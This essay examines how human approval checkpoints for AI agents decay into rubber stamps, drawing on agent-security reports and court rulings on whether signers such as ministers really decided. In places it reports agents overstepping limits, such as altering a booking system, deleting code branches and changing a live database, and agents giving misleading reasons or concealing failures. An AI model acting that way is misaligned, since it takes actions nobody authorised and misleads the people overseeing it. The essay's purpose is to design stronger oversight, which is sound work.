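# Designing human approval checkpoints for AI agents that are more than rubber stamps

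## What an approval checkpoint is and how it turns into a formality

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions in other software, such as sending a payment or deleting a file. At an approval checkpoint, the software around the agent stops, shows a person (the approver) what the agent is about to do, and waits for a yes or a no. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examines 21 agent products and finds that 15 pause for approval in some form. But people tend to say yes. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of permission prompts.

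Most current agents run on a language model, which can only produce text on its own and needs tool calls to act. Developers give the model a list of tools, such as ones for searching a database, sending an email or paying a supplier. To use a tool, the model writes a short structured request that names it and fills in the details, such as the supplier's number and the amount. An ordinary program reads the request, carries it out and passes the result back to the model, which then produces its next request. A long task can take hundreds of these rounds. Nothing changes outside the model until the program executes the call, so the natural place for a checkpoint is between the request and its execution.

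Many tool calls need no checkpoint, since reading a file or running a search changes nothing. Checkpoints are worth using for consequential actions, which are costly, hard to undo, or affect people outside the task. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives permanent deletion, outgoing messages and payments as examples of irreversible actions that call for a person's approval.

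A small case from August 2026 shows why checkpoints are needed. A notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-security agency, cites an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not approved and the assistant could not reverse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes more serious incidents from the company's internal log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of code, and another tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness, meaning that the agent pursued the user's goal beyond what the user had authorised. An agent can also be mistaken about what an action will affect,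 follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or document (prompt injection), or pursue a goal of its own. A checkpoint is supposed to stop the action whatever the cause.

### From proposal to record

A company might use an agent to manage its supplier accounts. The agent reads invoices and proposes payments and changes to supplier records, such as a new bank account number. An employee in the finance department approves or refuses each proposal. This check can become a formality in a different way at each step between the proposal and the log entry.

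The problem starts with the agent's proposal, whose details may be guesses. Anthropic describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job"; the agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name, and tried to delete it. An accounts agent can match an invoice to the wrong supplier in the same way, and the employee who reviews the proposal will see no sign of the guess. The agent's explanation may also be misleading, so an approver who judges only the explanation has not checked the action itself. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what drove their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures.

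Next the system selects which proposals a person will see. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual order. Rules that forbid certain actions apply first, then rules that allow low-risk ones, and whatever remains goes to a person. These are standing rules, fixed in advance for every action of one kind, and they can let too much through. Many products offer an "always allow" button, and each click widens what the agent may do without asking. Wang and colleagues found no principled mechanism for narrowing it again. Some users turn the prompts off altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports about agents and files and counts 80 in which automatic approval played a part.

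*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats a common piece of advice when it suggests that if users always approve a type of action, designers should consider letting it run without asking. This is sensible if the users were paying attention. But if they were rubber-stamping, meaning they would have approved whatever the proposal said, following the advice lets the action run without review because users weren't paying attention.

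The way a request is presented also matters. Some products show little more than "Allow this action?", and the most common prompt in daily use is the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The finance employee faces the same difficulty if the screen shows a supplier number and an amount but not that the supplier's bank details changed yesterday, and being careful won't make up for the missing information.

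Even when the screen is good, the approver still has to read it, compare it with something other than the agent's word (the invoice, the contract, a phone call to the supplier), and decide. The check can fail here through approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with many similar requests, or through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates approval fatigue with two imaginary systems. One sends its reviewer five actions a day, and the reviewer reads each carefully. The other sends five hundred, and the reviewer approves a malicious action late in the queue along with the rest. Other approvers lack the knowledge to judge. IMDA mentions people who have an agent write software they could not review themselves. For many agents, the approver is also the user, who wants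 the task finished and so may be reluctant to stop it.

The action that runs after an approval should be the one the person approved, but an approval can be taken to cover more than that. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies warn about systems that check a permission once, at start-up, and keep relying on the result after it is out of date. Anthropic found a similar mistake in an automated reviewer it built, a model that checks proposed actions in place of a person. In most of the dangerous actions the reviewer let through, it had recognised the danger but had taken something the user said or approved earlier as consent. If an action goes ahead because nobody answered in time, the system is treating silence as approval. IMDA recommends refusing by default when the human supervisor can't be reached.

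An approval that has become a formality leaves only a record, typically a name, a time and the word "approved". The Directorate's guidance includes a scenario in which an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every action carries a trusted identity. A human name in the log can mislead in the same way, since an employee who spent six minutes on a payment and one who clicked without reading leave identical entries. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that where approvals are pro forma, the agent has more autonomy than the company's policy states. The company is then running a largely unsupervised agent while its records show human approval.

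### What a single yes covers

Approving each action separately is the most common arrangement. It gives the approver the most control over each step but also causes the most interruptions. Wang and colleagues note that a single request for a coding agent to rework a program's login module can trigger dozens of approval prompts.

Plan approval replaces these with one decision at the start. The agent lists the steps it intends to take, and the person accepts, rejects or edits the list. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. But an agent can depart from its plan as soon as it meets something unexpected. The coding agent Devin deals with this by adding another checkpoint at the end, where a person reviews the finished code before it joins the main project.

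A batch groups several proposed actions, with their details already filled in, under one decision. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends batches for cases like five related file changes, which a person can judge better together than one by one. But when a batch puts sixty supplier payments behind one button, the approver can easily end up checking only the total.

With review after the fact, the agent acts without waiting for approval and someone inspects the results later. This carries little risk when changes are easy to undo. In auto mode, for example, Anthropic lets its agent edit files inside a project without asking, because the project's version history lets the user inspect the edits afterwards. Later review is much less useful for a payment to a fraudster, because the money has usually gone by then.

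*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) holds that approving every action of an agent across a long task is "impossible by construction". That seems right, but it does not rule out having a person decide on the few consequential actions. The same work recommends combining forms of oversight according to the stakes, with individual approval for actions that exceed a set value or involve vulnerable people.

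### Three purposes of sign-off

People who ask for "human approval" may want different things. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish several roles for the human in an automated system, including correcting errors, justifying decisions, carrying accountability, adding friction and serving as a "warm body". The three purposes that matter most for checkpoints are catching errors, giving a decision legal authority, and making someone responsible for it.

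Most people expect an approval checkpoint to catch errors. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, tells federal agencies to divide the handling of payments between different people to reduce error, waste and wrongful acts. The additional person can catch an error only by looking at something that could reveal it.

Legal authority is a separate matter. A law, a contract or a company's own rules may allow only a certain person to commit the money, and the payment is then authorised only if that person approves it. That person can still approve a mistake, and a sensible decision can lack authority if someone else made it. In 2026 a federal judge struck down the termination of more than 1,400 US humanities grants partly because the wrong person had made the decision, the Miami Herald reported.

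Responsibility determines who must answer for a loss. Under the US federal statute *Responsibilities and relief from liability of certifying officials*, an official who certifies a payment must repay it if an inaccurate certificate made the payment improper. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, may lift that liability if the official relied on official records and could not have discovered the truth "by reasonable diligence and inquiry". Someone who approves a payment is not always liable for it. In GAO's *Veterans Affairs--Liability of Alexander Tripp* (2005), a director who had approved an improper payment was not personally liable because he was not the designated certifying officer.

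Approval failed at all three purposes in a case involving an error much like one an accounts agent could make. GAO's *Comments on NSF Employee's Indebtedness Waiver* (1994) describes how a program officer at the National Science Foundation entered the code for the Aerospace Research Corporation on a contract that belonged to the Aerospace Corporation, so the automated payment system used the wrong name and address. The employee who entered the payment could not see the address on the screen. The certifying officer handled between 3,000 and 4,000 payments a month, and under the agency's procedure he compared the total with the voucher but did not verify the payee. He certified the payment, and $115,691 went to the wrong company. Nobody noticed until the Aerospace Corporation telephoned to ask where its money was. By then the agency could not recover the money, and the company that had received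 it later filed for bankruptcy.

The payment was officially certified, but the certification had caught nothing. GAO relieved the certifying officer of liability because, with so many payments, it would be an undue burden to make him examine the documents behind each one. That seems fair to him, but it also means he was excused because of the same volume of work that had made his check a formality. As a remedy, the Foundation left his task unchanged and required the employee who examines vouchers to compare names and addresses earlier in the process.

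Conversely, a reviewer can be held responsible for an error they had no chance of catching. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and warns against using that person as a scapegoat. A company that wants its checkpoint to catch errors should be suspicious of a design that mainly provides someone to blame.

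### The accounts agent in numbers

Suppose the accounts agent proposes 600 payments and supplier-record changes a day, and each takes six minutes to review properly. A careful approver would refuse six of them, such as a duplicate invoice or a new bank account number that came from a fraudster's email. These figures are invented and rounded to keep the arithmetic simple. Over a month of 21 working days, the agent would make 12,600 proposals, three to four times as many as the certifying officer at the National Science Foundation handled.

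If one person gets all 600 proposals in an eight-hour day and takes no breaks, she has 48 seconds for each. Reviewing them all properly would take 60 hours, so she can properly review only 80 in a day. If she picks those 80 at random, reviews them without error and approves the other 520 unread, she will on average see fewer than one of the six proposals that deserve refusal. Her catch rate, the share of such proposals that she refuses, would be about 13%.

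Her approval rate would look fine. A flawless approver would approve 594 of the 600 proposals, or 99%, and someone who approved all 600 without reading them would be right 99% of the time. On an ordinary day, neither the approver nor her manager would see much sign that anything was wrong.

The remaining questions are how a judge, an auditor or the company itself can tell a real decision from an automatic approval when both leave the same record, and how to build a checkpoint at which the person actually decides.

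## Who really decided: how courts look behind a signature

Courts have long dealt with a problem that approval logs also raise, which is that a signature doesn't show whether the signer made the decision. A law gives a power to one official, an order goes out under that official's name, and someone harmed by the order claims that the official never decided anything. The judge starts with a name and a date, about as much as an auditor of an approval checkpoint would have. American courts take the question in stages, and the early stages favour the official.

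### Getting past the signature

Courts begin with the presumption of regularity, the assumption that officials did their duty properly unless clear evidence shows otherwise. A signature therefore counts as proof of a decision until a challenger produces such evidence. The Supreme Court relied on the presumption in *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926), when it upheld the sale of German chemical patents that the government had seized during the First World War.

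The best evidence of whether an official really made a decision is often the official's own memory, which challengers can rarely get at. That limit comes from the Morgan cases, four Supreme Court decisions between 1936 and 1941 about the fees of livestock agents at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents alleged that the Secretary of Agriculture had signed an order setting maximum fees without hearing or reading the evidence. In 1936 the Court held that such an order would be invalid. Assistants could collect and sift the evidence, but the person who decided had to consider it. The agents later questioned the Secretary at length about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. In 1941 the Court said that he should never have been questioned this way, because judges can't be and officials deserve the same respect.

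*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) set out when a court may still question an official about how he reached a decision. The Secretary of Transportation had approved an interstate highway through a park in Memphis. The law forbade this if there was a feasible and prudent alternative, and he had recorded no findings on why there was none. The Supreme Court held that findings recorded at the time largely protect an official from questioning, because a challenger must first make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. If there are no such findings, questioning him may be the only way to review the decision. The Court also refused to rely on sworn statements that officials had prepared for the lawsuit, since these were explanations after the event.

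A challenger who gets this far can give the court evidence about who controlled the outcome. The 2026 ruling on the US humanities grants gives examples of such evidence, including text written by a chatbot.

### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities is a US agency that funds work such as historical research, archives and museums. By law, its chair awards the grants after receiving recommendations from a council. In the first three days of April 2025, letters carrying the name of the acting chair, Michael McDonald, terminated more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations and individual grantees sued. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled on 7 May 2026 that two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit set up to cut spending, had made the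 decision instead of McDonald.

In July 2025 McMahon found that the grantees had not yet shown they were likely to prove that DOGE had acted without legal authority. The government had handed over 27 documents as its complete record, and none of them explained who had selected the grants or how. In December, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the judge ordered a wider search and overruled the government's objections to having its officials questioned under oath. About 3,700 more documents followed. As in *Overton Park*, the lack of an explanation from the time of the decision helped make it possible to question the people who had made it.

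Some evidence may be missing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* reports that the plaintiffs alleged McDonald had set messages on the app Signal to delete themselves after a few days. But McMahon could reconstruct the decision almost day by day from the emails and spreadsheets that came out.

Agency staff first rated every grant since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "N/A" for its connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects that the president had recently ordered agencies to stop funding. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE, who were both in their twenties and had no background in the humanities, took over the list. Fox wanted to end more grants, so he gave ChatGPT the short description of each of the 1,162 that staff had rated "N/A".

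Fox's prompt began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for a yes or no with a brief explanation, in under 120 characters. Fox also told ChatGPT to avoid two stock phrases, according to the American Historical Association's *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026). He did not define DEI, and neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for an edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome, because the project "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". It also answered yes for a whaling museum that had promised visitors an inclusive experience.

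Fox merged these answers with the staff ratings into one spreadsheet, which listed 1,057 grants as DEI. According to the plaintiffs' filing, each entry in its "DEI Rationale" column was either a note that agency staff had found a connection or ChatGPT's explanation, copied word for word. Fox and Cavanaugh also reviewed about 400 grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged. They treated any that did not fit the new administration's priorities as wasteful.

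McDonald received the list without learning where the explanations had come from. When lawyers questioned him under oath, he said he hadn't known about ChatGPT and did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to end. He also agreed that some of the explanations made no sense.

On 31 March Fox wrote to McDonald about "pressure from the top" and asked him to say if he was "no longer interested" in staying on their side. Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. McDonald replied on 1 April that there was no justification for cancelling a grant where the stated rationale showed no DEI component. But he added, "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff drafted the letters and typed "/s/ Michael McDonald" at the bottom, and Fox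 sent them from an account outside the agency. About 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

### Which facts carried the finding

Some of these facts matter more than others in determining who had control. Agency heads often let other people draft letters and add their signatures, and it would not have mattered who typed McDonald's name if he had chosen the grants. Not telling him about ChatGPT made it harder for him to judge the list, but a badly informed official can still be the one who decides.

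The overruled objection matters much more. McDonald said that some grants should continue, but they ended anyway. McMahon concluded that McDonald could recommend sparing a grant but could not overrule DOGE. According to the plaintiffs' filing, Fox and Cavanaugh barred him from recommending any grant related to DEI and, among the rest, let him recommend only those about the American Revolution or those whose loss would reflect badly on the administration. Shortly before the letters went out, Fox and Cavanaugh also added grants to the list, including one for Holocaust education at a Catholic university. McDonald testified that he considered that grant neither DEI nor wasteful.

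He confirmed all this in an email of 1 April, when he had no lawsuit to win. Other officials at the agency saw it the same way. The head of its research division told grantees that ending their fellowships "was not an agency decision", and the chief information officer wrote that DOGE had cancelled an award without staff like himself realising it.

The government relied mainly on McDonald's later testimony that he "was the final decider". Such testimony is often enough to send a case to trial, because a judge deciding on the documents alone, as McMahon was, must draw reasonable inferences in favour of the side she rules against. This procedure is called summary judgment. But McMahon applied an exception for self-serving testimony that the rest of the evidence thoroughly contradicts. McDonald's own email contradicted him, and he accepted that Fox had prepared the list. Adam Wolfson, a senior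 colleague who later became acting chair himself, conceded that the email was "hard to reconcile" with the claim that McDonald had the last word.

McDonald also could not explain the results. When lawyers asked him why the agency had kept a grant for 200 encyclopedia entries on Virginia in the Revolutionary era while other projects that dealt with inclusiveness had lost theirs, he had no idea. McMahon treated this as a sign that McDonald had exercised no real authority. It would be weaker evidence on its own, because someone who had decided 1,400 cases many months earlier could forget the reasons for most of them, and a fluent account could come from someone who had decided nothing but had studied the file. Here it is supported by what McDonald wrote at the time.

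McMahon declared that the terminations had no legal effect and barred the government from enforcing them. The order rests on three grounds, and the finding about who decided supports only the first, that DOGE had no power over the grants. The other two are that the government discriminated against viewpoints, in breach of the First Amendment, and used race, sex, religion and similar traits to choose which grants to end, in breach of the Fifth. Both could have invalidated the terminations even if McDonald had chosen every grant himself.

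The ruling may not be final. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the case was still open when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse updated its page in late August. The plaintiffs have a separate appeal about closed offices and programmes. The appeal court was due to hear argument in it on 29 May 2026, according to the American Council of Learned Societies.

### Whose words the AI's labels were

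The government also argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this outright and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. She compared the argument to that of a lawyer who blames a chatbot for invented cases in a brief.

Fox's description of ChatGPT's answers as an "intermediary step" would have been a fair defence if he had then reviewed them himself, but neither he nor the government could name one grant he had kept after reading ChatGPT's rationale and disagreeing with it. Under questioning, he also endorsed several of the labels as correct.

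McMahon was applying constitutional limits on government, so her reasoning does not settle what a private company owes when its agent makes a mistake. But it suggests that a judge may treat an agent's stated reasons, including any flaws, as the approver's own when the approver passes them on unread. That would matter to the finance employee from the earlier example if the agent explained a change of bank details with "supplier confirmed by email" and she approved it on that basis.

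### Relying on other people lawfully

An official can rely on advisers, and even agree with them every time, and still be the one who decides. Wolfson testified that earlier chairs of the agency had accepted the council's recommendations "more than 90 percent of the time" because they trusted the expert review behind them. McMahon described that as the agency's normal practice and never suggested that those chairs had failed to decide. The figure is close to the 93% of permission prompts that users of Claude Code accept. A high rate of agreement is therefore poor evidence about who controlled the decision. Under the humanities statute, a chair could reject a recommendation and that would have settled the matter, but when McDonald disagreed with DOGE, nothing changed.

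A statute may also let an official delegate a power completely, so that the person who receives it makes the decision. British ministers don't always need such a statute. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a food company challenged the wartime requisition of its factory because a civil servant had made the decision and signed the notice. The Court of Appeal held that ministers have too many functions to attend to each one personally, so a responsible official may act for them. Under this rule, known as the Carltona principle, the law treats the official's act as the minister's own, and the minister answers for it to Parliament. The principle works because the minister has authority over the official and can give him instructions or move him to another job. McDonald had no such authority over Fox and Cavanaugh.

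An official may also follow advice and still be the one who decides, even if the advice has a minor flaw. In *Hot Holdings v Creasy* (2002), a mining minister had granted an exploration licence on his department's recommendation, and an official involved in the process held shares in a company that stood to gain. The High Court of Australia let the grant stand because the minister, who had no such interest, had made the decision, and the official's part in it was peripheral.

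An official who treats somebody else's view as binding makes a legal error that English courts call acting under dictation. *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970) is a standard example. A company wanted to dig gravel on farmland, and the housing minister had the power to decide its appeal. His policy was to release such land only if the agriculture minister did not object. The agriculture minister objected, so the housing minister refused the appeal. The court quashed the refusal because he had in effect given his decision to a colleague. He was entitled to consult the agriculture minister and give his objection great weight, but not to treat it as decisive in every case.

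Some automated workflows are uncomfortably similar to this case. Suppose a company tells its approvers to refuse every payment a fraud-detection model flags and release every payment it clears. The approvers still click, but the model's output determines the outcome each time, much as the agriculture minister's view did. If the company accepts that, it could automate the rule and stop describing the result as human approval.

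Courts are stricter still when the real decision-maker is outside the organisation. In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the federal communications regulator had let state commissions decide where competing telephone companies needed access to the established companies' equipment. A federal appeals court held that an agency may normally delegate decisions to its own subordinates, but not to outsiders unless Congress has authorised it. Subordinates answer to the agency, but an outside body may have its own aims, and delegating to one makes it harder to tell who is responsible. The agency could still ask outsiders for facts and advice, as long as it did not rubber-stamp what they provided.

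A regulator can do rather little and still count as keeping control. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a private company that helps the same regulator run a subsidy fund for telephone and internet services. Every quarter the company draws up financial projections, which take effect if the regulator does nothing for 14 days. The challengers said that the regulator merely rubber-stamped them. The Court upheld the arrangement because the company works under the regulator's rules and the regulator can change its figures. That seems right about who is in charge, but the arrangement would be a poor model for a checkpoint meant to catch errors, since nobody has to look at a projection before it takes effect.

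### Control without thought

In all these cases, the courts asked whether the person with the power could have produced a different result and was free to do so. They said much less about how well that person thought. In the humanities case, the plaintiffs also claimed that the terminations were arbitrary because nobody had considered the grants individually, but McMahon did not decide that claim. It was doubtful whether her court could hear it, and the plaintiffs had already won what they wanted on other grounds. So the ruling does not settle how much attention McDonald would have owed each grant if the choice had really been his. If he had held full control and accepted DOGE's entire list unread, the argument that led to the finding against DOGE would have been much harder to make.

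The finance employee is in a similar position. If she is free to refuse any proposal, a refused payment stays refused, and nobody pressures her to approve, she has as much control as a court could require, even if she approves most proposals unread. A colleague who reads every proposal carefully has no control if the finance director quietly reinstates whatever he refuses.

A company can find out fairly easily whether its approvers control what gets paid. It can look up the proposals they refused over the past year and see what became of them, including whether someone resubmitted the same payment to a more agreeable colleague or pushed it through another system. It can also ask who can reverse a refusal and what happens to a proposal that nobody answers. But if an approver has never refused anything, the company can't tell from her record whether a refusal would have stopped the payment,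 or whether she ever looked for a reason to refuse.

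## How much time and reading courts expect of the person who decides

Australian courts require officials to engage in an "active intellectual process", so an official who was free to decide either way can still lose a case for not having thought about the matter. The courts have mostly applied this test in challenges to ministers who cancelled visas. Ministers usually record the time they sign these decisions, so the judgments often show how many minutes a minister could have spent on a file. They often also give the file's page count. The duty applies to people who exercise public powers, not to a company's finance department.

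### What it means to consider a case

The requirement grew out of two decisions of the Federal Court of Australia. In *Khan v Minister for Immigration and Ethnic Affairs* (1987), Justice Gummow held that an official must give "proper, genuine and realistic consideration" to the merits of a case and be ready to depart from policy if the case calls for it.

*Tickner v Chapman* (1995) concerned a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia. Robert Tickner, the minister for Aboriginal affairs, had imposed a 25-year ban on work on the bridge to protect an Aboriginal site. The statute required him first to consider an expert's report and the public submissions attached to it, of which there were about 400. The submissions became available only the day before he signed, and his diary for that day was full. The court rejected his lawyers' argument that he had considered the submissions by reading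 the report, which reflected them, and by talking to an adviser who had read them. Chief Justice Black wrote that considering a submission "involves an active intellectual process directed at that representation or submission". Staff could sort the submissions and summarise some of them, but the minister had to consider them himself, even when he was in a hurry.

The person who challenges a decision has to prove that the official did not give it the required thought, and courts want clear evidence of this. Courts also try not to judge whether the decision was a good one, because that is the government's business, so a judge can't infer from a decision's harshness that nobody thought about it. The challenger needs evidence of how the official made the decision, and often the best available evidence is how long the official spent on it.

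### Forty-three minutes for two files

On 14 December 2016 the Federal Court set aside a minister's cancellation of two men's visas and ordered their immediate release from detention. The minister had linked both men to motorcycle gangs. His office had expected to lose, and two weeks earlier his chief of staff had asked for urgent advice on how to prevent the men's release. The judgment came at 4:15 pm. Officials emailed new files of about 370 and 330 pages to the minister's office at 7:37 and 7:43. The minister cancelled both visas again, one at 8:18 and the other at 8:25.

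The men sued again, and in *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), three Federal Court judges allowed five minutes for printing and sorting the papers, which left the minister at most 43 minutes for both files. If he finished one file before turning properly to the other, he had no more than 13 minutes for the 370 pages about Mr Carrascalao. The department's submissions and draft reasons alone came to 41 pages, and the department told him in the submissions to consider all the attached material too.

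The minister signed both sets of draft reasons without changing a word. The reasons repeatedly stated that he had "noted" or "considered" something, and that he had given full consideration to all the information. The judges held that such phrases should describe real states of mind, and that forming so many of them takes time. They added that he may have believed what he signed, but that his belief could not settle the question when he had too little time for the statements to be true.

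His strongest argument was that he already knew the cases because he had cancelled the same visas that April and May. The judges accepted that this could have helped. But more than half a year had passed, some of the material had changed, and he gave no evidence of what he remembered. Neither he nor his chief of staff testified, which made the judges more confident in their conclusion. They set aside both decisions and again ordered the men's release.

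Donnelly (2018) sees a paradox in the judgment. The judges found that the minister had not engaged with the cases as a whole, yet in rejecting the men's other arguments they went to some lengths to show that he had engaged with parts of them. For example, to the argument that he had paid only lip service to a letter from Mr Carrascalao's solicitor and two short letters attached to it, the judges replied that he had time to read them or the department's summary of them. They did not find that he had read this material, only that Mr Carrascalao had not proved otherwise. This is consistent with their main finding, because 13 minutes is enough time to read a few letters but not 370 pages.

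Donnelly's point has more force against another passage, where the judges treated a sentence in the signed reasons as a sign that the minister had considered whether to act without warning the men, although they had just refused to take similar sentences at face value. The judges could have explained this better, but the two positions can be reconciled, since the timing contradicted the minister's claim about the whole file and not his claim about this one question.

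### Eleven minutes or sixty-nine

In *Carrascalao*, the emails showed the earliest time the minister could have started. *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2019) was harder because nobody had recorded when the minister started. Frederick Chetcuti had moved to Australia from Malta at the age of two and served 24 years in prison for murdering his wife. The minister cancelled his visa, then agreed that the court should quash that decision, and planned to make a new one straight away. On 14 August 2017, staff put a file of about 130 pages on the minister's desk at 9:16 am. At 10:14, a legal officer told the minister's office that the court had quashed the old decision. The minister signed the new one at 10:25.

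The minister had 69 minutes to read the file if he began when it arrived, but only 11 if he waited for the news from court, which his lawyers conceded was too little. The trial judge had needed more than 20 minutes to read a single 46-page attachment. At that speed the whole file would take nearly an hour, so the case depended on when the minister began reading.

The trial judge held that Chetcuti, who had no lawyer, had not proved that the minister started at the later time. On appeal, two of three judges found the later start more likely than not. The legal officer had emailed the minister's office that the minister was "now able to consider the submission", and the submission's heading called for him to consider it after the court case had ended. But a staff member had noted that the file was for him to consider while he waited for the news, and starting early would have been sensible.

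A mistake in the minister's signed statement influenced the majority most. The statement said he had considered all the information provided by Chetcuti or on his behalf for this decision, but there was none, because nobody had told Chetcuti that a new decision was coming. The majority thought a minister who had spent enough time on the file would probably have noticed the mistake.

The majority also drew an inference from a missing witness. Under the Australian rule in *Jones v Dunkel*, if a party fails to call a witness and doesn't explain why, a court may infer that the witness would not have helped that party. This can make a judge more confident in an inference that the evidence already supports, but it can't replace missing evidence. Judges are reluctant to apply the rule to ministers, who could spend much of their time in court if they had to explain every decision in person, and the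 majority left open whether to apply it to this minister's own failure to testify. They did apply it to his failure to call the liaison officer who had reported that the file was on his desk, since she could probably have told the court when he started on it.

Justice O'Callaghan dissented. He thought that the minister had probably read the file while he waited, and that a standard phrase left in a form didn't show how long he had spent. He has a point about the phrase, because people skip standard wording even when they read the rest carefully. But the lack of a witness from the minister's office seems to me more telling. The majority could also draw on *Burgess v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2018), in which another judge found that the minister had spent no more than 15 minutes on a file. The emails in that case were similar, and nobody from his office had explained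 them either.

### Whether a summary is enough

In these cases, the ministers were supposed to read most of the file, or at least did not argue otherwise. A minister who can lawfully read only a summary needs much less time. In Joseph McQueen's case in 2024, Australia's highest court, the High Court, settled whether that is lawful.

McQueen, an American, had lived in Australia for 22 years when he went to prison for drug offences and automatically lost his visa. He asked the government to restore it and sent a large bundle of forms, letters and reports. More than a year later the minister, Alex Hawke, chose to decide the case himself. Hawke's department gave him a 13-page summary, 15 pages of draft reasons for refusing, and the documents themselves, according to *To Cut a Long Story Short* (McClure and Theodorakakos, 2025). The attachments ran to 230 pages.

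Hawke received the folder in Canberra at about 10 am on 13 April 2021 and refused the request at about 4:20 pm the next day, after travelling to Sydney by car. The government produced a photograph to prove that he had decided. It showed a ring binder open at the signed page, on somebody's lap beneath a steering wheel.

The trial judge inferred that Hawke had read only the summary and the draft reasons. "Sign here" tabs showed him where to sign. He was to record his decision on the first page before he turned to the reasons for it, and the folder contained no instruction to read McQueen's own documents. In *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2022), three appeal judges agreed with the inference. They added that nobody had marked any page of the folder or its attachments, though they gave this little weight. Hawke had signed reasons stating that he had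 considered McQueen's representations. The judges thought he had probably treated the summary and the representations as the same thing, and did not think he had lied.

Both courts held that this was unlawful. The appeal judges reasoned that McQueen's papers were meant to persuade, and that a summary could lose what made them persuasive. On 11 June 2020, two days before he was due for release on parole, his partner wrote to ask that he be allowed home. The authorities took him into immigration detention the next day. The summary combined her letter with her other statements, so a reader would have missed that the detention followed her letter. The summary also split McQueen's handwritten account of his life among the department's headings. The judges pointed out that Hawke could have passed the case to an official if he did not have time to read the papers.

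All seven judges of the High Court disagreed, holding in *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024) that a minister may read only a summary if the material is suitable for summarising and the summary covers the essential content accurately and fully. They did not accept that this summary was deficient, so Hawke's refusal stood.

AUSPUBLAW's *Departmental advice in ministerial decision making* calls the judgment "somewhat mundane", because Australian law had long let ministers rely on accurate summaries that included the material facts. McClure and Theodorakakos think the appeal judges were right, and that the High Court put administrative efficiency ahead of what parliament seems to have intended for a power with such serious consequences.

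The High Court's rule is more workable, because a minister with hundreds of files can't read every page and a good adviser will find the important passage faster. But it makes the decision depend on the quality of the summary, which a minister who reads nothing else can't judge. Somebody has to compare the summary with the documents, and a court will do that only if the person affected sues.

### When the summary comes from whoever wants the approval

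Relying on a summary is safest when its author has no stake in the decision. The High Court's rule suits a civil service whose officials are supposed to be impartial and to tell the minister about facts that count against their own recommendation. If officials can't be assumed to do this, a minister who reads only the summary lets its author decide which facts he sees.

The visa cases give some reason to doubt the assumption even for civil servants. The officials who wrote the submissions in *Carrascalao* knew that the minister's office wanted to keep the two men in detention. In McQueen's case, the department drafted reasons for refusing to restore his visa but none for restoring it. The trial judge saw nothing wrong with that, because the law required written reasons only for a refusal, but having those reasons already drafted did make refusing easier.

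An AI agent that proposes a payment and then describes it to the approver is more like an applicant who summarises his own application. Even without deception, its summary will probably repeat any mistake in the proposal, such as the wrong supplier.

So a company should not take *McQueen* as support for letting approvers read only what the agent wrote. The ruling requires the summary to be accurate and complete, and the agent's own assurance is not evidence of either. A person or program independent of the agent would have to compare the summary with the invoice and the supplier's record before the approver could reasonably rely on it.

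The judges in *Carrascalao* set out the limits of even an honest and independent summary. If the summary is materially deficient, a court may infer that the minister did not decide properly. Summaries also work better for facts than for arguments, which can lose their force when somebody else restates them. A supplier's invoice number and bank account are easy to summarise, but the supplier's explanation of why a disputed bill is fair may be worth reading in full.

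### One hour and forty minutes

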